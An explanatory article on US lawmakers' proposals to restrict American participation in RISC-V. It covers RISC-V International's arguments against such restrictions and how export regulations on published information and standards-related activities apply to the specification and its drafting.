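# RISC-V International's response to proposed US export controls, and the law on published chip standards

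## RISC-V, its standards body and the proposals to restrict work on it

RISC-V (pronounced "risk five") is an instruction set architecture (ISA), which specifies the instructions a processor executes and serves as the interface between software and hardware. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing it in 2010. Anyone may build a RISC-V processor without paying a royalty, unlike processors that use the two dominant architectures, x86 from Intel and AMD and the architecture of the British company Arm. RISC-V International, a Swiss non-profit association, maintains RISC-V as a public standard.

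The American companies Google, Nvidia and Qualcomm use RISC-V, as do the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba. Since October 2023, several US lawmakers have asked the Commerce Department to use its export-control powers to restrict American work on RISC-V. They fear that China will use it to design processors without depending on technology the United States can withhold. RISC-V International, the standards body, has responded that governments should leave open standards alone.

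### Specification, implementation and chip

RISC-V International compares an instruction set to a vocabulary, with words such as add, subtract and multiply. In RISC-V, the line `add x5, x6, x7` adds the numbers in registers x6 and x7, which are small storage slots inside the processor, and puts the result in x5. The specification also defines how to encode that line in 32 bits. Fifteen bits identify the three registers, five bits each, and the other seventeen identify the operation as addition. If the sum is too big for the register, the processor drops the excess bits and continues. Programmers can rely on all of this on any processor that follows the standard.

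Engineers still have to design a circuit that carries out these instructions. They decide how to build the adder, how many instructions to run at once and how to keep data close at hand, and those decisions affect how fast the processor runs. Their design is called an implementation. One implementation of RISC-V may run a disk drive and another a server, but both use the same 32-bit instruction to add two numbers. A company may keep its implementation secret, publish it or sell it. The start-ups SiFive and Tenstorrent license their designs to other firms, according to *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

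A chip is the physical object that a factory makes from a design. Its performance depends on both the factory and the design, and RISC-V may be only a small part of the chip. Qualcomm, for instance, has put more than 650 million RISC-V cores (individual processing units) into its devices, some of them inside Snapdragon phone processors. "RISC-V technology", the phrase lawmakers tend to use, can therefore mean a public document, a trade secret or a physical chip, and a rule aimed at one may not cover the other two.

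American chip controls have mostly covered the chips themselves and the machines that make them. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that the controls of 2022 and 2023 do not reach chip architectures "except in narrow circumstances". It adds that the specialised AI chips targeted by those controls usually run on their makers' own instruction sets. RISC-V competes mainly in general-purpose processors. CSET explains the concern about RISC-V by predicting that these processors will eventually exceed BIS's performance thresholds, because they keep getting faster and BIS does not intend to loosen the thresholds. By then, a free instruction set with plenty of software written for it would help Chinese firms design the processors that the United States wanted to deny them.

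### The association and its move to Switzerland

Krste Asanović, a Berkeley professor, and the graduate students Yunsup Lee and Andrew Waterman started RISC-V in a laboratory funded largely by Intel and Microsoft. Press reports often mention Pentagon support. RISC-V International says the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded some of the early processors and a good deal of later research, but not the definition of the instruction set.

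Thirty-six founding members set up the RISC-V Foundation, a US non-profit, in 2015 to maintain the specification. Its successor, RISC-V International, now does this. Engineers from member organisations draft and debate new instructions in working groups, and the association then ratifies and publishes the result. It also controls the RISC-V trademark, which members may use on processors that comply with the specification. It does not make processors or distribute designs.

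The foundation had more than 325 members in November 2019, according to Reuters' *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*. In 2025, CSIS counted over 4,600 across 70 countries, including universities and individuals as well as companies. It found that 12 of the 24 premier members, the top paying tier, were based in China and nine in the United States.

The same Reuters report was the first to report the move. Calista Redmond, then the foundation's chief executive, told the agency that the group had faced no restrictions so far but that members were "concerned about possible geopolitical disruption". The board had approved the move unanimously. Redmond would not say which members had prompted it. The new association was formed in Switzerland in March 2020.

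People still disagree about why RISC-V International moved. The organisation maintains that it was not responding to any one country, company or government, and that the move does not get around any existing restriction but only "alleviates uncertainty going forward". CSIS writes that it left to avoid possible breaches of US sanctions against Huawei and other Chinese members. The dates slightly support RISC-V International's account, since it first spoke of moving in December 2018, five months before the United States blacklisted Huawei. But the two accounts are similar, because members feared that Washington might one day cut some of them off and wanted the standard to be based outside the United States if that happened.

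### The export rules in outline

The relevant rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial goods, software and technology, including "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Most items in the United States, and most items of American origin anywhere, are "subject to the EAR", meaning that the regulations cover them. Whether such an item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. Many everyday products are subject to the EAR but do not appear on its control list. These are classified as EAR99 and usually do not need a licence.

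In the EAR, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as drawings, process recipes or the know-how one engineer passes to another on a call. An email may be enough to export it. A finished RISC-V chip is a good, and a company's confidential design files are technology or software. The RISC-V specification is also information, but anyone can download it, and the EAR has separate provisions for published information and for standards work.

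The RISC-V debate often refers to the Entity List and to deemed exports. The Entity List names organisations to which exports of specified items need a licence. For some of them, including Huawei, even EAR99 items need one. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the rules treat as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department still uses this power. Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that in 2026 the department sent the AI company Anthropic a private letter limiting access to a model from abroad and by foreign nationals inside the United States.

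A US-person control restricts what Americans may do or support, even where no controlled item changes hands. BIS used one in October 2022 to stop Americans from servicing certain chipmaking equipment in China. CSET considers such a control the agency's "only clear option" for RISC-V. BIS cannot stop a Swiss association from publishing a document or a Chinese engineer from joining a working group in Switzerland, but it can order Americans not to take part in such work.

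### What the lawmakers asked for in 2023

The first public calls for restrictions came in October 2023, when four members of Congress gave statements to Reuters, whose report ran in The Standard of Hong Kong. Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, made the most specific proposal, that Commerce require any American person or company to get an export licence before engaging with Chinese entities on RISC-V technology. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted BIS to act and said he would pursue legislation if it did not. Senator Marco Rubio, a Republican, called for broader export controls without saying which. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, feared that the export laws could not be made to work for open-source technology at all and thought "a dramatic paradigm shift is needed". Kevin Wolf, an export-control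 lawyer who had served at Commerce under President Obama, told Reuters that governments seldom regulate open discussion of technology, though it is not impossible, and that the existing chip rules might provide a legal framework.

Gallagher's idea became a formal request within weeks, when eighteen lawmakers, five of them Democrats, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on 1 November 2023. They argued that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, allowed Commerce to make Americans obtain a licence before "engaging" with China on RISC-V or any "other instruction set architecture" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). They wanted the government to learn from licence applications what American firms were doing with Chinese ones, and to be able to refuse licences that would let expertise pass to China.

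The request is very broad. The lawmakers did not define "engaging", so the word could cover both selling a secret processor design to a Chinese customer and commenting on the wording of a public document. "Other instruction set architecture" would also cover x86 and Arm. The lawmakers also compared their plan to licences that Commerce already required for "other semiconductor architecture technologies", which is hard to reconcile with CSET's account of the controls. CSIS's *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development* goes further than CSET and says that the 2022 restrictions did not cover chip architectures.

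The lawmakers' reasons still deserve consideration. Western firms own most of the intellectual property behind processor design, and Washington has used that. Announcing the *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Safeguarding American Chip Design* (2023), the House Select Committee on the CCP called this dominance "a chokepoint that the United States has leveraged". RISC-V offers a way around it. The lawmakers quoted Ni Guangnan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who had tied RISC-V to "technological self-reliance", and cited reports that Biren, a Chinese AI chip firm on the Entity List, was working with it. They noted that a Chinese industry association had just formed a RISC-V committee whose leading participants included HiSilicon, Huawei's chip arm, and the National University of Defense Technology, both also on the Entity List. They also believed that much of the work at the Swiss association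 drew on American engineers. Their concern is about the people who write the specification and what they teach each other, so it does not depend on the specification being secret.

The lawmakers expected RISC-V to bring significant benefits to American industry and did not want to end it. They proposed an open collaboration among the United States and its allies that China could not profit from, but they did not explain how anyone would keep an openly published standard from Chinese readers.

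Their most striking claim is that China "reportedly" accounted for 50% of all RISC-V chips shipped worldwide in 2022. The footnote cites an article by Ni, a prominent advocate of RISC-V in China, not shipment data. The figure may be right, but it counts units, and RISC-V's early market was in embedded processors, the small controllers inside other products. It is therefore little evidence of who makes the advanced processors that export controls are meant to target.

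The letter closed with five questions, which covered Chinese dominance, security risks, work with US companies, connected devices in critical infrastructure, and whether a 2021 executive order about supply chains could help. Nellis (2023), in *US lawmakers press Biden for plans*, reported that the lawmakers wanted to use that order to impose the licences. The letter, however, attributes the licence power to the 2018 Act and mentions the order only in connection with cybersecurity and risks to US industry.

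### Commerce's reply and Warner's letter

The Commerce Department replied in April 2024 without committing to a licence rule or ruling one out. In the reply, which Reuters saw and Free Malaysia Today reported in *US reviews risks of China's use of RISC-V chip technology* (2024), the department said it was "working to review potential risks" and to assess whether it had powers that "could effectively address any potential concerns". It added that it would have to act carefully to avoid harming US companies in the international groups that work on RISC-V. Earlier controls on 5G technology had already obstructed American firms in standards bodies that included Chinese companies.

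A narrower request followed on 30 September 2025, when Warner (2025) wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, with three proposals. BIS should look more closely at open-source and standards organisations that give Chinese firms governance roles. It should consider using its deemed-export authority where US firms contribute to projects in which companies on the Entity List, or on a separate list of people and firms denied export privileges, have governance roles. It should also identify the important open organisations across key technologies and write guidance for American companies on whether to join them and use what they produce.

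Warner's position had moved some way from 2023. He accepted that BIS has historically read the EAR as not applying to most open source, and he wanted it to go on doing so, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, in *Warner Pushes Trump Administration to Address U.S. Companies Enabling PRC Technology Advances* (2025). He targeted corporate membership bodies that are open source "in name only". Besides RISC-V, he named the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees a widely used AI software framework, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which sets a networking standard for supercomputers. The 2023 letter would have required a licence for engaging with China at all, whereas Warner's concern begins when a blacklisted company helps to govern the project. Deemed export controls are an odd fit for this purpose, because deemed exports happen inside the United States, while much of the work on RISC-V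 takes place online among people in many countries.

Warner wrote that Chinese firms, including Phytium and Huawei, made up "nearly half" of the board of directors. RISC-V International's board page in late November 2026 shows a director from each of those two companies, but the overall Chinese share is smaller than Warner wrote. Six of the 22 directors (27%) are from organisations based in China: Huawei, Phytium, ESWIN, Stream Computing, the Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip and the RIOS Laboratory.

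The board may have looked different when Warner wrote, but "nearly half" would mean ten Chinese directors out of 22, four more than now. Elections do not explain such a drop, because the candidate list in RISC-V International's *2026 Board of Directors Elections* (2026) shows that all five current elected directors were on the board before the vote. The other 17 directors represent premier members, so several of those seats would have had to change hands within about a year. CSIS, using 2025 figures, described a board split among the United States, China and Europe with the Americans slightly ahead, which also makes "nearly half" doubtful. Warner's staff may have meant the premier tier, where the Chinese share was half, but that is a guess.

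No public answer from BIS to Warner has come to light, though the agency may have replied in private. No 2026 bill or rule aimed at RISC-V has come to light either. When a House member questioned Kessler about the agency's policies in July 2026, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", S&P Global reported.

Congress has since worked on chip legislation, but not on instruction sets. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists four bills that lawmakers were pressing in November 2026, covering congressional power over AI chip exports, tracking the location of AI processors, chipmaking equipment, and Chinese firms' rental of computing power abroad. Days later Commerce issued a rule against remote access to advanced AI chips. John Moolenaar, who signed the 2023 letter and now chairs the select committee, welcomed the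 rule in a statement published by the committee, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), which does not mention RISC-V. Reuters also reported that lawmakers criticised the administration for refusing to add dozens of Chinese companies to a key trade blacklist. If that blacklist is the Entity List, the refusal also affects Warner's proposal, because his deemed-export idea would apply only where a director's employer is already on a government list.

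## RISC-V International's argument against restrictions

The association made its case in two blog posts while Calista Redmond was chief executive. RISC-V International (2023) published the first on 9 October 2023, soon after the lawmakers' statements to Reuters. The first post warned against restricting open standards and, as HotHardware noted in *RISC-V Issues Open Standards Warning As US Lawmakers Mull Restrictions*, never mentioned China. Redmond's *RISC-V Impact on Technology and Innovation* (2024) followed on 29 April 2024, within a week of the news that the Commerce Department was reviewing RISC-V.

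Redmond argues, roughly, that the RISC-V specification is a shared public document that contains no company's secrets, and that firms everywhere can already use it. Redmond concludes that restrictions on Americans would keep little from China, while the United States would lose its say in how RISC-V develops. Most of the argument's five premises are true, but they support less than RISC-V International suggests.

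### RISC-V is a standard, and companies compete on implementations

Redmond compared RISC-V to Ethernet, the standard for wired computer networks. An Ethernet cable connects two machines without determining what either can do. RISC-V connects software to hardware in the same way, and companies compete on the processors they build. The history of x86 supports this. Intel's Pentium and AMD's Athlon ran nearly identical versions of x86 on radically different internal designs, according to *The US-China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards* (2024), an analysis by ITIF, a Washington technology-policy think tank. ITIF adds that American industry experts do not rate China's RISC-V processors highly and blame the difficulty of implementation, not the architecture.

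A shared specification gives a company little advantage over its rivals, but it can help Chinese chipmakers as a group catch up with American ones, which is what worries the lawmakers. CSIS quotes Serge Leef, a manager at DARPA, who thought it "not unlikely" that RISC-V would let China "save 20 years of engineering and catch up to Western technology overnight".

"Overnight" is too strong, since ITIF says firms typically need more than a decade to master the implementation of an architecture. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told NPR he thinks RISC-V is helping Chinese firms innovate more quickly, though "it's not handing them a finished product" (Feng, *Amid U.S.–China chip rivalry*, 2026). RISC-V International can hardly disagree, since its 2023 post promises that open standards let any company "innovate faster" instead of recreating what already exists.

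The benefit is probably also larger than the Ethernet comparison suggests. Frank Gürkaynak, a chip designer at ETH Zurich who sits on the association's board, says in Swissinfo's *How Switzerland could shape the chip industry's power balance* that "making a new processor is not that difficult". The hard part is connecting the software to it, which takes hundreds of years of combined work. Google, Red Hat and other companies are jointly developing open-source software tools for RISC-V, and a Chinese firm that adopts the standard can use them too.

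### The association publishes specifications and supplies no chip designs

RISC-V International says it does not provide "chip design, open source cores, proprietary IP, or implementations". It had this policy before the dispute. Himelstein (2023), then the association's chief technology officer, explained in *RISC-V*, a post from May 2023, that it did not want to favour one implementation over another. Free, ready-made designs come from other organisations, such as lowRISC and the OpenHW Group, which the association works closely with but does not run.

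That does not settle the lawmakers' worry that American expertise was being "funneled" to China through the association, as the House Select Committee on China (2023) put it. Expertise might spread through the discussions engineers must have before they add an instruction, about how much circuitry it needs, which programs it speeds up and why the alternatives are worse. The final specification gives the result and may leave out most of this reasoning.

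People in these discussions often also design processors. According to RISC-V International, Ken Dockser, the board's secretary, has written several extensions (optional sets of extra instructions) and defines high-end processors at Tenstorrent. Himelstein wrote that instructions one vendor invents for its own chips often end up in the standard.

The association has not answered this point directly. It published its 2023 post three weeks before the letter, and Redmond did not address the point in 2024. The association came closest in the 2023 post, where it said that members contribute on a "non-proprietary basis" or develop the material in the open. RISC-V International says that work on the specification takes place on GitHub, a website where people share and edit code and documents. A Chinese engineer can read whatever is public there without attending a meeting.

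ITIF offers a better defence, which is that most companies will not bring secrets into RISC-V discussions because they would be giving them away for free. This is persuasive about trade secrets but less so about ordinary expertise, which engineers may share without thinking of it as property. ITIF itself warns that if Washington excluded American firms, they would stop understanding why specialised instructions took the form they did, and Chinese firms would gain an advantage in hardware design. If that is right, participants learn things that are not in the published document, though how much is unclear. ITIF knew of no specific incident behind the lawmakers' concern, and the letter does not describe one.

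### The specifications reveal no more than proprietary vendors already publish

According to the 2023 post, RISC-V's specifications contain no more information than the owners of proprietary architectures publish about theirs, and the "only difference" is that companies may use RISC-V without a licence from an owner. ITIF likewise describes the proprietary Arm and x86 architectures as publicly accessible, and *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, hardware designer Huang's open letter to President Biden, calls x86 "openly documented". Programmers need to be able to look up a processor's instructions to write software for it.

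But the lawmakers object to that one difference, because a government can block a licence. Senator Mark Warner complained in the letter his office published (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025) that Chinese companies were selling RISC-V chips without needing a licence "that could be withheld by BIS" for an American or British architecture. RISC-V's supporters like the architecture for the same reason. Alessandro Aimar, founder of the Swiss chip start-up Synthara, told Swissinfo that companies no longer had to depend on "an architecture whose supply the US could restrict". Krste Asanović, one of RISC-V's creators, told NPR that India, Europe and Japan, as well as China, had been "very worried about U.S. controlling the technology".

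The association is right about the information, but permission to use the standard matters a great deal. Its best reply is that it has already given that permission. RISC-V International says it holds its intellectual property under licences open to any company "regardless of jurisdiction". Design & Reuse's *RISC-V Is Inevitable, State of the Union Keynote Argues* (2026) identifies Asanović as chief architect of both the association and SiFive. He told NPR that trying to control the standard was "illogical" because it is online and free to use. He argued that even if the United States could control it, China would create its own open architecture.

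This is a strong reply about existing instructions, because a rule against American participation would not restore the licence whose absence concerns Warner. Such a rule might slow the writing of new instructions, but only if Americans contribute work that other members could not easily replace.

### No single company or country controls the standard

The 2023 post describes the members who develop the specifications as "evenly distributed in North America, Europe and Asia". The board's make-up supports the claim that nobody has control. Chinese organisations hold six of the 22 seats, the chairman works for Qualcomm, and none of the four officers represents a Chinese organisation.

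The House letter described the association as "increasingly dominated" by Chinese firms, but their share of its premier tier, though large, has been steady. *Tech war* (Che, 2022) reported that half of the 20 premier members were Chinese, and the share was the same in 2025.

The description "not controlled by any single company or country" is accurate, but it does not answer Warner, who objected to Huawei and Phytium having any part in governing the standard while they are on the Entity List. A company can shape a standard without controlling it. Below the board, Huawei and Alibaba sit with Google and Qualcomm on the Technical Steering Committee, which considers proposed instructions. David Chen of the Chinese firm Stream Computing is vice chair of the association's group on artificial intelligence and of the committee that oversees applications and tools.

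It is less clear what these roles allow a Chinese company to do. CSET worries that China could steer the technology's development or introduce vulnerabilities. Either would be hard to do unnoticed while American engineers work in the same groups and the results are public. Redmond argued in 2024 that public scrutiny makes the standard more secure, and CSET suggests that the US government support American participation to reduce these risks.

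### A country that withdraws loses influence

Redmond wrote in 2024 that limiting American participation would harm US economic and technological interests and cede influence over standards. She argued that the more a country contributes to a standard, the more it may influence the standard's direction.

The argument that restrictions would reduce US influence over the standard is in tension with the claim that companies do not compete at the level of the standard. If the specification gives no company an advantage, the United States loses little by giving up its influence, but if that influence is valuable, Huawei's influence is also a reason for concern.

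The two claims can be partly reconciled. Members want a standard that suits their products, and having one is valuable even if nobody learns a secret. Andrea Gallo, Redmond's successor, gives an example in Investment Reports' *Andrea Gallo* (2026). A company may need new instructions for tensor operations, the bulk arithmetic behind AI models. It has a reason to get them into the standard, because creating them alone would cost more and cause compatibility problems.

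However, Chinese members benefit in the same way, so the association cannot claim that influence over RISC-V is harmless. It can still reasonably argue that Chinese companies will have some influence anyway and would have more if the Americans left, but this argument depends on the work continuing without the Americans.

Redmond's warning also differed from the lawmakers' request. They asked for licences, and a company that obtained one could stay. In practice the difference may be small. Chinese and American engineers work in the same groups, so a licence rule could affect almost every meeting, and a company would be absent while it waited for approval. Even Warner's narrower deemed-export proposal might cover the whole of RISC-V International, because Huawei and Phytium are on the board.

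### "A standard, not open source"

Lawmakers usually call RISC-V open source. Rubio spoke of "open-source chip architecture", and Warner of "open-source software" in "advanced semiconductor designs like RISC-V", as The Standard reported. Redmond answered in her 2024 post that "RISC-V is a standard, not open source".

The association distinguishes open source software, whose code anyone may obtain, change and pass on, from an open standard, which is a specification that anyone may use. Its example of an open standard is the one for shipping containers, which lets factories everywhere build boxes that fit the same ships. The association compares RISC-V to a dictionary, which defines words but "can't run programs". Redmond also stressed stability. Once the association ratifies an instruction, it freezes the definition so that software written for it will keep working. A company may add its own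 instructions within the specification's limits, but if it goes beyond them it may not call the result RISC-V.

The association has not always distinguished open standards from open source. HotHardware found that before 2023 the association had described RISC-V as an "open source, ratified ISA", and suggested that anxiety about open-source technology may have encouraged the change in wording. The lawmakers' campaign cannot have been the original cause, because Himelstein was already explaining the distinction in May 2023, five months before the campaign began. RISC-V International still praises "open source standards" in a passage about DARPA on its About page.

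The distinction helps the association because a lawmaker who hears "open source" may wrongly imagine that it gives China finished processor designs. But the distinction does not affect the objection about licences, since a Chinese company needs nobody's permission to use RISC-V under either name.

By insisting that RISC-V is a standard with formal governance, the association distances it from open source and may even hurt its own case with Sen. Mark Warner. He would spare most open source and act against the corporate membership bodies that his office likened to "economic cartels". The association is fairly close to that description, because its members pay for their places in the top tier and companies hold most of the board seats.

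### The leadership since 2025 and the export rules

Redmond left at the end of 2024 (RISE Project, *Fond Farewell to Calista Redmond, RISC-V Int'l CEO*, 2024). Gallo, previously the association's vice president of technology, took over in May 2025 (Oliver, *Andrea Gallo Takes Over as RISC-V International's New CEO*, 2025). He has said much less about restrictions than she did.

Harold reported in *RISC-V's new CEO charts path to global adoption* that Gallo does not see geopolitical tensions as a threat to RISC-V's role. The association posted a summary of that interview, *Jon Peddie Research* (2025), four days before Warner sent his letter. In March 2026 Gallo told Swissinfo that the association was "fully compliant with trade regulations in every country" and that its Swiss base showed its neutrality. When Investment Reports asked him in July whether regulation or geopolitics had become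 a bottleneck, he answered "Not at all". He added that ISO/IEC JTC 1, an international standards committee, had recognised RISC-V International in 2025 as an organisation that may submit specifications to it.

No public reply to Warner from Gallo or the association has come to light. Gallo's remarks repeat parts of Redmond's argument, chiefly that companies cooperate on the standard and compete on implementations. The remarks do not address the blacklisted firms on the board. The association may see no reason to reopen the subject while BIS is not acting on it.

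Gallo's assurance about compliance also repeats an earlier one from Redmond, who wrote in 2024 that the association's policies and procedures "comply with all existing export control policies". This does not address the complaint of the lawmakers, who asked for new rules because they thought the existing ones allowed too much.

Redmond also endorsed an interim rule that BIS issued in September 2022. She said it had "resolved issues" about releasing certain technologies during standards work, and warned that changing it could affect many other standards. Her support for the rule suggests that standards work can sometimes involve technology that BIS controls, since the rule would otherwise be unnecessary. But BIS wrote the rule for standards work in general, so it is not evidence that RISC-V's own meetings involve controlled technology.

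## What US export law says about published specifications and standards work

Two sections of the EAR exclude most RISC-V standards work from the regulations. Section 734.7 excludes published information, and Section 734.10(b) excludes some unpublished information that people share while they write or apply a standard. BIS wrote both sections and could change them.

### What counts as published

Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published" once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A processor manual that a company gives to any customer who signs a confidentiality agreement would not qualify, because the customer is not free to pass it on.

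The current text, in eCFR's *Published*, lists five ways material can count as published. These are examples, so others may qualify too. The obvious one for RISC-V is posting on a website open to the public. Public libraries also count, as do subscriptions that anyone can buy and unlimited distribution at a conference or trade show that the interested public can attend. The fifth covers some work that is not yet public. An author may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, provided the author intends it to become public if it is accepted.

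Published information is not subject to the EAR, so Huawei can receive it without the licence it needs for items that are, even those classified EAR99. When a newspaper asked about RISC-V after the US blacklisted Huawei in 2019, the former Commerce official Kevin Wolf said published technology was "not affected by Entity List prohibitions", according to Akin Gump's *Kevin Wolf Quoted by Nikkei Asian Review on Exception to Restrictions*.

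A document can count as published under US export law even if readers must pay for it. Some standards bodies give their final standards only to members who pay dues, and they asked BIS whether those standards counted as published. BIS replied in the Federal Register (2024) that cost and membership do not matter, provided any interested member of the public could pay the dues and join.

BIS gave a weaker answer to a commenter who pointed out that virtually all standards carry copyright notices and that some standards bodies go to court over copying, which looks like a restriction on further dissemination. BIS declined to amend section 734.7 and said the new section on standards made a change unnecessary. But the new section still requires that the standard is or will be published, so the question remains. RISC-V avoids this problem because its manuals carry a Creative Commons licence that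 lets anyone copy and share them.

Section 734.7 has two exceptions. Encryption software in control-list entry 5D002 stays subject to the EAR even when it is public, unless its source code meets separate criteria. The EAR also applies to files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. The RISC-V specification includes optional instructions that speed up encryption, but it is a document and the encryption exception covers software.

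The two exceptions matter more as precedents. In both, BIS has kept control of public files that a machine can use directly. A specification can't be used that way, but an open-source processor design comes closer, since engineers can feed it into the software that prepares a chip for manufacture. Public designs are outside the EAR today, but BIS could justify a third exception for them more easily than for the RISC-V specification.

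### Unpublished drafts and section 734.10(b)

People who write a standard also exchange a lot of unpublished material, such as early drafts, rejected proposals and explanations given in meetings. After the US added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, American companies could not be sure they were allowed to share this material when Huawei's engineers were present.

BIS relaxed the rules in three steps. The first, in June 2020, let companies release certain technology to Huawei in standards organisations without a licence. The second, a September 2022 rule that Redmond endorsed, extended this to other companies on the Entity List and to some software. It applied only to companies listed solely under section 744.11, the list's general provision, so it excluded the more than 400 entities that BIS had added on other grounds since June 2020. Both rules waived the licence requirement but left the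 information subject to the EAR.

In July 2024 BIS went further and removed the information from the scope of the EAR, because it worried that Americans were losing influence over standards. The EAR therefore no longer restricts sharing it with someone who works for a company on the Entity List, a Chinese military end user or a Russian agency.

Section 734.10(b) defines a standard broadly, as a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for products "for common and repeated use". The RISC-V specification fits this definition. Covered activities include developing, revising, interpreting and implementing a standard, and testing whether products conform to it. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"*, a guide for open technology projects, notes that coverage depends on the nature of the activity, so a body like RISC-V International needs no official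 status.

Two conditions apply. The standard must already be published, or the participants must intend to publish it. The Linux Foundation suggests that meeting minutes could document the intention. The information must also belong to one of a few lightly controlled categories:

- EAR99;
- items controlled for anti-terrorism reasons only, which mostly affects countries such as Iran and North Korea;
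- specified technology and software for cryptography;
- some spacecraft technology and software, which BIS added in October 2024.

Most technology that BIS controls for national security reasons therefore remains subject to the EAR, even if an engineer discloses it in a standards meeting and everyone there intends to publish the result.

### The November 2026 rule

Neither section appears to have changed since 2024. Section 734.7 was last amended in April 2024, according to the version of the code dated 13 August 2026. Section 734.10 was last amended in October 2024, according to BIS's April 2026 *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

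The only later event that raises a doubt is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November. It amends ten parts of the EAR, including part 734, which contains both sections. But the changes BIS lists concern data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, chip exports to five countries where BIS fears diversion, and the checks that chip factories must make. BIS also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that it had never enforced. None of these changes involves published information or standards. The repeal probably explains why part 734 was amended, since that rule had added a provision there on AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

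### Five cases

A ratified RISC-V specification on a public website is published, so it is not subject to the EAR, and an American may email it to Huawei. Kevin Krewell, a processor analyst at TIRIAS Research, said in The China Project's *U.S. restriction on Chinese use of open-source microchip tech would be hard* (2023) that he could not see how any government could stop Chinese companies from building processors with RISC-V.

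The rules are harder to apply to a standard still in draft. Suppose an American engineer discusses a proposed instruction with a Huawei engineer in a RISC-V International working group. If the draft is already on a public GitHub page, it counts as published. Otherwise, section 734.10(b) will usually exempt the discussion, because the group intends to publish the standard and a plain description of an instruction is probably EAR99 at most.

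An American engineer would need a licence to tell Huawei how to build some circuits, because that information is controlled for national security reasons. This is most likely to happen in work on RISC-V's vector instructions, which apply one operation to a whole row of numbers. Entry 3E002 on the control list covers technology for developing or producing certain processor cores that handle 32 bits or more, including cores with a vector unit that can do more than two floating-point calculations at once. It covers only information peculiarly responsible for the controlled feature. Defining what a vector instruction must compute probably falls outside the entry, but detailed advice on building a fast vector unit may fall within it. A company could avoid the licence requirement by publishing the advice first, but few companies would want to give it away.

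The next case, sending a complete but unpublished vector-processor design from the United States to a Chinese firm, is much easier to decide. If the design meets the terms of 3E002, the sender needs a licence, whether or not the Chinese firm is on the Entity List. The same rule applies to RISC-V, Arm and x86 processors. The entry excludes technology for "multimedia extensions" and for some cores made with old manufacturing processes, so the sender would have to check whether either exclusion applies. Under the foreign direct product rules, a chip made in another country from 3E002 technology that is subject to the EAR is also subject to the EAR if Huawei, or another company with the same Entity List designation, is a party to the deal.

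Section 734.10(b) covers "implementing" a published standard, which a RISC-V processor does. Read literally, the section might let an American company send Huawei an unpublished, simpler design classified as EAR99 without a licence. BIS surely did not intend that, since it described the exclusion as a limited release of low-level technology in standards work. But the Linux Foundation notes that the section does not explicitly define the limits of a standards-related activity, and a cautious company would ask BIS before relying on the literal reading.

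An American consultant who advises a Chinese chip firm using only public documents transfers nothing that is subject to the EAR. BIS also directly controls some activities of Americans, but only those involving nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and certain military-intelligence users, along with the chipmaking work it restricted in 2022. These controls don't cover advising an ordinary commercial firm on an instruction set. The consultant would still have to be careful, because explaining an unpublished technique learned at a former employer could be an export of technology.

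The House lawmakers' proposal would make the most difference in this case. They wanted to require a licence for "engaging" with China on RISC-V, which the consultant does without exporting anything controlled.

Section 734.7 covers only technology and software, so using a published instruction set does not exempt a finished chip from export controls. If the chip meets the performance thresholds in entry 3A090, which covers advanced AI chips, exporting it to China requires a licence. Many chips made abroad are subject to the same control because their makers use American technology.

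The control also affects Chinese companies that design their own RISC-V chips and have them made abroad. Factories must presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule left designers without US government approval fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese designer can use the RISC-V specification freely but may still be unable to get its best chip made at a leading foreign factory.

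### Deemed exports

Warner wants BIS to consider using its deemed-export authority. Under that authority, BIS treats the release of technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Sharing technology with a Chinese engineer at a meeting in California could therefore count as an export to China. If the engineer joins by video from Shenzhen, the release is an ordinary export.

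Either way, the authority applies only to technology that is subject to the EAR. That excludes published specifications and, since 2024, most discussion of drafts. The authority therefore mainly covers unpublished technology with national security controls, which a company already needs a licence to release to a Chinese national. Under the present rules, Warner's proposal would do little more than make enforcement stricter.

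BIS could change the rules quite easily. Part 734 describes how far BIS has exercised its legal authority and expressly does not define the limits of that authority. BIS can also amend the EAR without inviting public comment first, as it did in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The simplest way to do what Warner wants would be to stop applying section 734.10(b) to projects in which companies on the Entity List hold governance roles. Americans would then need licences to share many unpublished drafts with Huawei, but Huawei could still read the final specification unless BIS also rewrote section 734.7.

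The extension could affect some RISC-V members because it postpones until 10 January 2027 a rule that would apply Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. If that rule takes effect, an American company will have to check who owns the other members before it shares anything that section 734.10(b) does not cover.

### Controls on what Americans may do

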